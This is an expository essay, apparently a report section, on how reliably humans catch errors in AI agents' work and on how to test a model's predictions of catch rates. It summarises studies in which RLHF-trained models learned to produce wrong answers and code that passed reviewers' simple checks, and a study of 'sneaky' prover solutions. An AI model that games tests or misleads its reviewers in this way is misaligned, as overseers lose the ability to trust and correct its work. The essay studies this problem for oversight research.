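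These averages conceal large differences between reviewers. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors reported in the first paper. Suppose every reviewer had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently of the others. The standard deviation would then be

$$\sqrt{9 \times 0.287 \times 0.713} \approx 1.4$$

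and it would be smaller still if some errors were easier than others. The actual spread is wider, so some reviewers must have reported systematically more than others. They may have been more skilled, or some of their colleagues may have stopped early.

There is some reason to suspect the latter, because Houghton notes that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified all the errors. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and nobody had asked these reviewers to list every error. The trial therefore measured how often people *report* an error in an ordinary review of a paper with fourteen errors, and the rate for a paper with only one could differ.

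Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Finding the flaw may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or careful reviewers may have been more likely both to find the flaw and to recommend rejection. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the study's context.

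Training had little effect on any of this. Time doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. Trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a review and untrained reviewers spent 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

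Credentials don't reliably identify the better reviewers. KevinMD describes a 2007 analysis of 2,856 reviews by 308 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which experience, academic rank and formal training in statistics or epidemiology did not significantly predict how editors rated the quality of later reviews. Those ratings are only a rough guide to how many errors a reviewer catches, but the result suggests that adding "with formal training in statistics" to a reviewer's description may give a model less information than one would expect.

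### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

A peer reviewer reads a finished manuscript, while someone supervising an AI agent can usually run its work, question the agent and change the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent in this way. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used the agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three.

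In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a "silent" defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. Participants had to run automatic checks before they could submit a function. Code with a silent defect passed these checks. Visibly failing code did not, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so they had reason to look further. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent about it.

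One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The rate varied enormously from one defect to the next:

| Task | What the silent defect did | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
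| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |

Only about a dozen people attempted each task, so the individual rates are rough. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to 38% for the Conflicts defect and from 43% to 95% for Billing. But these intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the easiest and hardest defects is unlikely to be chance. Waitlist and Equipment contain nearly the same mistake, since in both the code relies on the order of a list when it should use the times. Their rates are fairly close, as one would expect if the type of error helps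 predict how easy it is to catch, though two tasks can't establish this.

The Conflicts defect is a single comparison in which the agent wrote "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". To expose it by testing, a participant had to try two classes in the same room, one starting when the other ended. The Billing defect shows up as soon as someone enters a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues designed the defects and ran a pilot, but they say the difference in difficulty did not emerge there. A model asked to predict these catch rates would have to anticipate a difference that the researchers did not identify in advance.

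The 39% is the share of attempts that ended in a repair. Dissanayake and colleagues used people's messages to the agent, the examples they ran and their edits to trace what they did in each attempt. The traces show where the attempts without a repair went wrong.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did at least something beyond the required checks. In 23 attempts, the extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40 attempts, people examined a risk that arose from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They didn't see what the evidence meant in five of the 35. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28.

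Participants caught 45% of the defects (32 of 71) if a catch means noticing the defect, and 39% if it means fixing it. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the 72 tasks with correct code, so it's unclear how often participants "fixed" code that was not broken.

Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. How often participants handed multi-step work to AI agents had no detectable relationship with how many defects they fixed.

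The catch rate also rose within a single session. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three functions had done. They went beyond the automatic checks in about 91% of attempts in both rounds, but in the second they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

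A visible failure may have had a similar but briefer effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. When they compared all silent defects before and after a visible failure, regardless of how closely the defect followed it, participants had fixed 39% before and 40% after.

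These results mean that the description "a programmer with basic Python" leaves out a great deal that matters for a verifiability prediction. A model's prediction could be accurate for such a person in the second round and far too optimistic for the same person half an hour earlier.

### Mistakes that a web-browsing agent made by itself

Dissanayake and colleagues chose their defects, and acknowledge that their averages are specific to those defects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a program that lets a person watch and steer an AI agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

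In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, one of which was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed this error, but none of them reached the correct answer. The catch rate for this error was therefore 50% if catching it means noticing it and zero if it means correcting it.

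In other cases, it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and of the three people who realised this, one wanted to use the average price, another the maximum, and the third weekend prices only. In another task, one participant saw that the agent had returned five of the six relevant recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". A reviewer could likewise notice a planted error and accept it.

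In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each answer came with one of three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citations, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 39% of wrong answers correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the list. However, each format was tested on different tasks and included only two wrong answers, so the differences could come from the tasks. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

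The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly. The same could happen with the retailer's memo if the agent attached a tidy description of its method.

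For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the list with direct links into the record of the agent's work, and compared it with a version of the original interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely. Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference.

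Accuracy combines catches with correct acceptances, but working back from the published averages separates the two. With each interface, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, so the new interface did not help them find more errors. It did help them find errors faster, with successful catches taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

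### Confidence doesn't show which errors people caught

Both of these studies suggest that asking reviewers how sure they are that an output is correct can't replace planting errors and judging the reviews, even though it would take less work.

After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that their final code met all the requirements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants answered 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts where a silent defect remained. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. It hardly changed after they saw their results, even though they became much better at fixing defects. Confidence didn't vary with task difficulty either. Participants were equally confident about Attendance and Conflicts, though they fixed the Attendance defect three times as often.

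In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people were slightly more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one. With the original interface, confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.5 for wrong answers they caught and 3.6 for wrong answers they accepted. With the new interface, these averages rose to 4.2 and 4.8. Each condition had only 11 missed errors, and the confidence interval for the increase from 3.6 to 4.8 barely excludes zero. The researchers say the rows of green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to the higher confidence, because the interface also showed a tick when the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met.

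This is a serious problem for anyone who trains or tests a model on reviewers' impressions. If the tester counts "I checked this and I'm confident" as a catch, they will record most of the misses in the coding study as catches. A model trained to predict those labels would learn when people *feel* they have checked something properly.

Reviewers' sense of how thorough they were is somewhat more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate this separately, also on a 5-point scale, and the average was 4.14 when they had fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But the ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Someone who always answers 5 isn't necessarily more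 careful than someone who always answers 3, so a tester can't use a single rating to decide whether a stranger caught an error.

Time spent has a stronger relationship with success, but it is also hard to interpret. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on silent-defect tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the gap is surely because people who catch a defect then have to correct the code and test it again. Time is also a poor guide to which errors are easy to catch. The Conflicts task took 8.7 minutes on average and almost everyone missed the defect, while Billing took 6.1 minutes and most people fixed its defect.

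The sensors that participants wore didn't provide a substitute either. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, and a watch recorded their heart and breathing. None of the heart or breathing measures reliably separated fixed defects from missed ones, and eye-movement patterns were too inconsistent to rely on. The best behavioural sign of a fix was a pause in typing. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses.

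### What a model would have needed to know

If the coding agent had predicted a 0.8 probability that a reviewer would catch each silent defect, the same probability the retailer's agent attached to its memo, the expected number of catches in 71 attempts would have been about 57. Participants caught 28, or 32 under the more generous definition. They had far more to work with than the memo's reader, since they could run the code and question the agent.

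Predicting the correct average of 0.39 for every defect would not have helped much either, because it is too low by 0.36 for Billing and too high by 0.31 for Conflicts. To do better, the model would have to identify what would expose each defect and estimate how likely people are to try it. Most people who test a billing function will probably think of refunds, but far fewer will think to schedule one class at the exact minute another ends.

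The second judgment is harder because of the curse of knowledge, since the right test seems obvious once a model has identified the defect. A model can estimate an upper limit on the catch probability from what a person could find with the available tools, but people often fall well short of that limit, as OpenAI's contractors did with the inserted bugs.

The averages in these studies also can't serve as a general estimate of how well people check, because they depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. With the same people, agent and tools, the catch rate in the coding study would have been 32% without the Billing task and 46% without the Conflicts task. A tester who wants to score a model's prediction about a particular error therefore needs a catch rate for that error, measured with more than a dozen reviewers.

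## How time limits and working conditions change the catch rate

Even with hundreds of reviewers, a catch rate applies only to the conditions they worked under. The most obvious condition is time, and without a stated time limit a tester has no definite catch rate to compare a prediction with.

### A curve for catches over time

Suppose that some reviewers would never find a particular error, however long they looked, because they lack the knowledge or the materials to recognise it. The rest would find it eventually, and have the same chance of doing so in each further minute of looking. The chance that a randomly chosen reviewer has caught the error by time t is then

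$$P(\text{caught by time } t) = c\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$$

where c is the share of reviewers who would ever find the error and λ is the speed at which they find it. With c = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 per minute, reviewers divide up like this:

| Time allowed | Caught it | Ran out of time | Would never find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 minutes | 61% | 9% | 30% |
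| 40 minutes | 69% | 1% | 30% |

The catch rate more than doubles when the time limit rises from five minutes to 20. Another 20 minutes adds only eight percentage points, and the rate never exceeds 70%, however much time is allowed.

The search curve that Lijo uses has no such ceiling, so c is effectively 1. It can match the 61% at 20 minutes, but it then predicts 94% after an hour instead of 70%. Anyone who assumes that every reviewer would eventually catch the error will therefore overestimate how much extra time helps.

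Real reviewing will depart from the curve in some ways. Reviewers can't catch an error before they reach the page it's on, so the true curve may start flat. Reviewers also differ in speed. The fast ones find the error early, so those still looking are mostly slow, which flattens the curve later on and can make c look lower than it is.

Lijo tested the general shape of the curve on an AI reviewer that could look up a limited number of lines in company accounts. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which covered every line. The exponential curve fitted these results slightly better than a straight line, though it implies about 62% at three lookups. This is weak support for the exponential shape, and it isn't evidence about human reviewers.

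### Reviewers who stop early

Suppose 100 people review the memo with a 20-minute limit, but half of them get called away after five minutes. On the curve above, about 14 of the 50 who leave will have caught the error by then, and 30 of the 50 who stay will catch it by the end. The tester counts 44 catches in 100 reviews, but the catch rate is about 28% at five minutes and 60% at 20.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a trial early, and their solution works here. Each reviewer contributes only what the tester knows about them. Someone who caught the error at time t contributes the first expression below, and someone who stopped at time s without catching it contributes the second:

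$$c\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t} \qquad\qquad 1 - c\,(1 - e^{-\lambda s})$$

The tester multiplies these likelihoods across all reviewers and chooses the values of c and λ that maximize the product. People who left after five minutes then count as evidence only about the first five minutes.

Treating a reviewer who stops early as if they had been interrupted works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to their chance of finding the error. A fire alarm meets that condition. A reviewer who stops after six minutes because the memo looks fine would probably have done worse than average in the remaining time, so treating them as interrupted makes the estimate too high. This problem is realistic. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent about half as long on the defects they missed as on the ones they caught.

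For a prediction about "a reviewer with 20 minutes", the tester usually doesn't need this correction. The prediction covers everyone given 20 minutes, including those who stop sooner, so the right figure is the share of that whole group who catch the error. The tester needs the curve to estimate the catch rate at a different time limit. The safest way to fit it is to assign reviewers limits of, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes at random, so that differences in the catch rate come from the limits and not from the sort of person who stops early.

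Some of the time limits must be long, because groups of reviewers with different values of c and λ can have about the same catch rate in short reviews. Reviewers with c = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 catch 28% of errors in five minutes, and so do reviewers with c = 1 and λ = 0.065. After an hour, the first group has caught 70% and the second 98%.

### Telling "ran out of time" from "looked and missed"

The curve shows how misses divide between these two kinds on average, but classifying a single review requires knowing what the reviewer did. An analyst who never opened the table with the wrong figure didn't get to the error, while one who read the table and marked it as sound looked and missed it. A tester can also record everyone's answers when the limit expires, then let a random subset continue. The errors this group catches in the extra time are ones they had missed because time ran out.

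Lijo could make this division exactly, because the AI reviewer could see only the lines it requested. In one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it requested a line that exposed the error. It had requested no such line in the 16 reviews where it missed an error, so more checking would have fixed every miss. The division is less clear for people, because some of Dissanayake's participants produced evidence that exposed a defect but didn't understand what it meant.

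Forcing reviewers to answer hides the difference. Suppose reviewers must say "right" or "wrong" when time runs out, and those who haven't found the error guess. At five minutes, 28% have found it and half of the other 72% guess "wrong", so the apparent catch rate is 64%. Asking reviewers to point to the error removes most of these lucky guesses.

### Two timed studies from 2024

Both of these studies kept the time limit fixed and asked whether training changed how well people could check a model's work.

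Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong outputs more convincing. They gave 35 freelancers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

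The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The students' pay also depended on their stated confidence. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and an incorrect one $1. At 75%, a correct verdict paid $4 and an incorrect one $2. Answering "unsure" paid $2. A student who thought a program was 60% likely to be wrong could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming to be certain it was wrong and $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

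| Task and training signal | Incorrect verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The catch rate for programs fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, counting any wrong program that reviewers did not approve as caught. The time limit, pay and pool of reviewers stayed the same, and the model's accuracy barely improved. A catch rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be out of date after the next round of training.

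It's hard to say how much extra time would have helped. The freelancers used all three minutes both before and after RLHF, on passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so most of them can't have read the whole text carefully. The students used an average of 540 of their 600 seconds before RLHF and 558 after. But wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before RLHF, while some passed all three to five of the student's tests afterwards. Spending extra time on more tests of the same kind wouldn't expose such an error, which suggests that training lowered the ceiling c and not just the speed λ.

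The models were small by later standards, and the programming model didn't learn directly from human approval. Wen and colleagues noticed in a pilot that people relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded true correctness instead, people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each one was correct. The prover sometimes had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes a "sneaky" one that was wrong but convincing. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder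 to fool.

Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and had to guess if time ran out. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors whose answers were no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. They report human accuracy only in charts. When the prover was trained only for correctness, people's accuracy and speed both dropped noticeably, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. When the verifier was also used in training, people's accuracy rose from round to round. By the end, it matched their accuracy on the untrained prover's solutions, although the trained prover solved far more problems.

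In an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, the contractors became worse over the rounds at judging the sneaky solutions, which are the closest thing in the study to planted errors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Later work supports parts of both studies but does not settle how well people can check the answers. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong answers became harder to judge after preference training, in line with Wen's result, but their raters were language models. Kirchner and colleagues had reported that the checkable prover solved about 60% of problems, against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a larger gap with smaller models, 22.3%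 against 57.0%. They then let one model solve the problem and trained a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them any better.

### How rare the errors are

Planted-error tests often contain far more errors than reviewers would meet at work, and visual search experiments suggest that this raises the catch rate. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

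*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes what changes when targets are rare. People decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects in each image. They also become more reluctant to report a target, so false alarms fall along with catches. (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes false alarms as rising, but a general reluctance to report should lower both.)

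Reviewers who rarely encounter errors stop checking sooner, which has the same effect on the curve as a shorter time limit. If the analysts use all 20 minutes when half the memos are flawed, but only eight when one in 50 is, the catch rate on the example curve falls from 61% to 39%. The actual drop for memos is uncertain. Memo reviewers decide when to stop, as radiologists do with screening images, but they have to follow an argument rather than spot a shape.

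Testing at realistic error rates takes many reviews. To get 40 reviews of flawed memos, a tester needs 80 reviews if half the memos are flawed, but 2,000 if one in 50 is. The tester can reduce the total by running the main test with frequent errors, then repeating it for a few of those errors with reviewers who see errors rarely, to estimate how much the catch rate differs.

A second reviewer may not close that gap. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their mistakes don't cancel out.

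Lijo offers a different explanation for missing rare errors, in which the reviewer is perfectly rational. Checking costs time, and so does a missed error. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, κ the mean number of minutes it takes to find one, R the minutes needed to repair it and D the minutes lost later if nobody catches it. A reviewer who minimises the total expected time will check for

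$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{D - R}$$

minutes if q is above the threshold q†, and won't check at all if it is below. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and D is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. The chance of catching an error then depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Share of drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Chance of catching an error |
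|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% |

Although the errors are equally hard to find in every row, an agent that improves from 10% of memos wrong to 2% and still predicts a catch rate of 0.92 becomes badly overconfident. In the model, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% until the reviewer stops checking, so a better agent saves the reviewer time without making the finished work more reliable.

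Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. The prompt gave the price of a lookup and of a missed error. At those prices, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the prompt gave an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every line, and from 10% up, all of them did. Checking rose with the error rate, but in a jump instead of gradually as the formula predicts.

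### Feedback, pay and knowing about the test

Reviewers who know that a tester has planted errors have reason to expect more errors and to search for longer. They may also look for signs of editing, such as a sentence that clashes with its neighbours. Godlee's trial found no clear effect of knowing about the study, but that result covers only journal reviewers. For the memo, a sensible approach is to tell all reviewers that some memos may contain mistakes, without giving a rate. To measure the warning's effect, the tester can withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

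Feedback also changes behaviour. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to improve the detection of rare targets, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. A tester who tells reviewers after each memo whether they missed something is therefore training them during the test.

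Planted cases don't necessarily make people more vigilant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them among breast-screening images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Pay has some effect on the catch rate. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. A bonus for catching errors therefore probably won't make up for errors being rare.

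### What help the reviewers have

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people judged difficult questions with help from a model. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time.

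The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

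GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. The freelancers were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their scores imply that, on average, they rejected slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer.

Researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence rose less than it did for correct answers, so the research had some value. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the wrong answer and took this as support for it. The suggestions may have contributed, because experts thought only 39% of those for the wrongly answered questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

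The detection curve can only rise with time, so it can't show reviewers catching an error and then changing their minds. Someone who doubts a wrong answer after two minutes but trusts it after 20 has gone from a catch to a miss. In tests where reviewers can talk themselves out of a correct suspicion, the tester should record each reviewer's verdict at several points and check whether the catch rate ever falls.

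Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in the right answer were shorter (4.5 messages on average, against 5.6 for the rest). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, in which case they couldn't have caught its mistakes. The freelancers in the main experiment weren't experts in the subjects, so specialists with the same 20 minutes might do much better.

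### Whether reviewers see the prediction

An analyst who sees a high prediction may stop checking sooner, which could make the prediction false. Lijo's formula shows how. Suppose that 10% of memos contain an error, that an error takes ten minutes to find on average, and that the other costs are as before. An analyst who knows this will check for 17.7 minutes and catch 83% of errors. If the prediction persuades them that errors take only five minutes to find, they will check for 12.3 minutes, expecting to catch 92% of errors but catching 71%.

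A warning may not be enough to prevent this. In one version of the experiment in which the prompt understated the error rate, Lijo also told the AI reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the stated rate unverified but still checked nothing. People may respond differently.

To measure how people react to seeing a prediction, a tester can show some reviewers the model's number, others a number moved up or down at random, and others no number. If people who see 0.9 on a memo catch fewer errors than people who see 0.5 on the same memo, the number caused the difference. Comparing memos with high predictions to memos with low ones wouldn't isolate this effect, because the errors in the high-prediction memos may be easier to catch.

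### What a study has to record

Each of these conditions can change the catch rate even when the error stays the same, so the tester should record all of them, along with the reviewer group and the rule for what counts as a catch.

| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Time | The limit, the time each reviewer used and why they stopped |
| Answers | Whether reviewers had to guess when time ran out, and whether they could change an earlier verdict |
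| Error rate | The share of outputs with an error, the number of errors in each, and what reviewers knew or believed about the rate |
| Knowledge of the test | Whether reviewers knew that it was a test and that it included planted errors |
| Feedback and pay | Any practice rounds, when reviewers learned their results, and what they earned for catches, misses and false alarms |
| Materials and help | Access to code, data, the internet or an AI model, and any advice on what to check |
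| Model version | Which version wrote the outputs, and any training since |
| Prediction | Whether reviewers saw it, in what words, and before or after their first verdict |

Suppose the agent predicts a catch rate of 0.6 for an analyst with 20 minutes and access to the code, in an office where 2% of memos are wrong. A study that gives analysts the same time and access but puts errors in half the memos might find a catch rate of 0.75. The agent's prediction may have been too low, or the analysts may have looked harder because they kept finding mistakes. The tester can find out by running more reviews with errors in only 2% of memos, or can ask the agent for a new prediction that assumes half the memos are wrong and test it on new reviewers.

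## Estimating a catch probability when reviewers disagree

A planted-error study produces a table with a row for each error and a column for each reviewer, and each cell records whether the reviewer caught the error. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, produced a very small table of this kind while preparing a test of AI agents. Fukui asked three people to identify any problems in a software specification, without hinting that it contained planted errors.

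| Planted error | Programmer | Psychologist 1 | Psychologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data must be processed both instantly and once a day | Raised a related concern | Missed | Missed |
| Search code lets users slip in database commands | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Software tracks employees and buries the opt-out | Raised a usability concern | Caught in full | Raised a concern about access rights |

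Fukui counted all three people as having detected the tracking problem. A stricter judge might accept only the first psychologist's answer, which would lower the catch rate from 100% to 33%. A tester therefore has to deal with disagreement among reviewers about what is wrong and among judges about which comments count as catches.

### A share of reviewers, not a majority vote

Suppose 40 analysts review the retailer's memo and 24 catch an error. The right target for the model's prediction is this proportion, 0.6, because a manager who gives the memo to one analyst has a 40% chance of picking someone who misses the error. Researchers who collect human judgments often settle such splits by majority vote, which would record this error simply as "caught".

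Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that using the majority answer instead can make a perfect account of human judgment score worse than a flawed one. In their data, 100 people per item judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. They imagined an "oracle" that always gives the exact share of people who chose each answer, and scored it with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model.

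The same thing would happen with catch predictions. If 60% of reviewers catch each of ten errors, the majority verdict is "caught" every time. A model that correctly predicts 0.6 would look badly underconfident, and one that predicts 1.0 would look perfect.

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with people's answers item by item. When they adjusted RoBERTa's confidence with a standard correction, its calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the proportions of people who gave each answer fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

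A later paper, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), measures calibration against a different target, the answer of a randomly drawn annotator. In one artificial dataset, annotators split 70/30 on an ambiguous group of items. Correcting the model with majority labels reduced its calibration error against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its error against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) also found that, for cyberbullying ratings, a correction fitted to the proportion of annotators who chose each label brought predictions closer to those proportions than one fitted to majority labels.

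Tao's approach suits a planted-error study because each cell in the table records what one reviewer did. The tester can score a prediction of 0.6 against 24 catches and 16 misses without taking a vote. However, calibration can't show that a model gives 0.6 to easy and hard errors alike. Detecting this requires the item-by-item comparison that Baan and colleagues recommend, which needs many reviews of each error.

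Some offices do decide by majority vote. If three analysts review each memo independently and each has a 0.6 probability of catching an error, the majority will miss it about 35% of the time. The right catch probability to predict for that office is about 0.65, still well below 1.

### When judges disagree about what counts

A judge who misreads the rule adds errors to the table, but differences between reviewers are part of what the study is meant to measure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction in human labels between what annotators believe and how reliably they express it.

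To measure agreement between judges, the tester can have two of them independently mark the same comments. In this invented example, they mark 100:

| | Judge B: catch | Judge B: miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: catch** | 40 | 12 |
| **Judge A: miss** | 8 | 40 |

The judges agree on 80 comments, but they would agree on many even if they assigned their verdicts at random. Judge A accepts 52% of the comments and judge B accepts 48%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52, or about 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges achieve:

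$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

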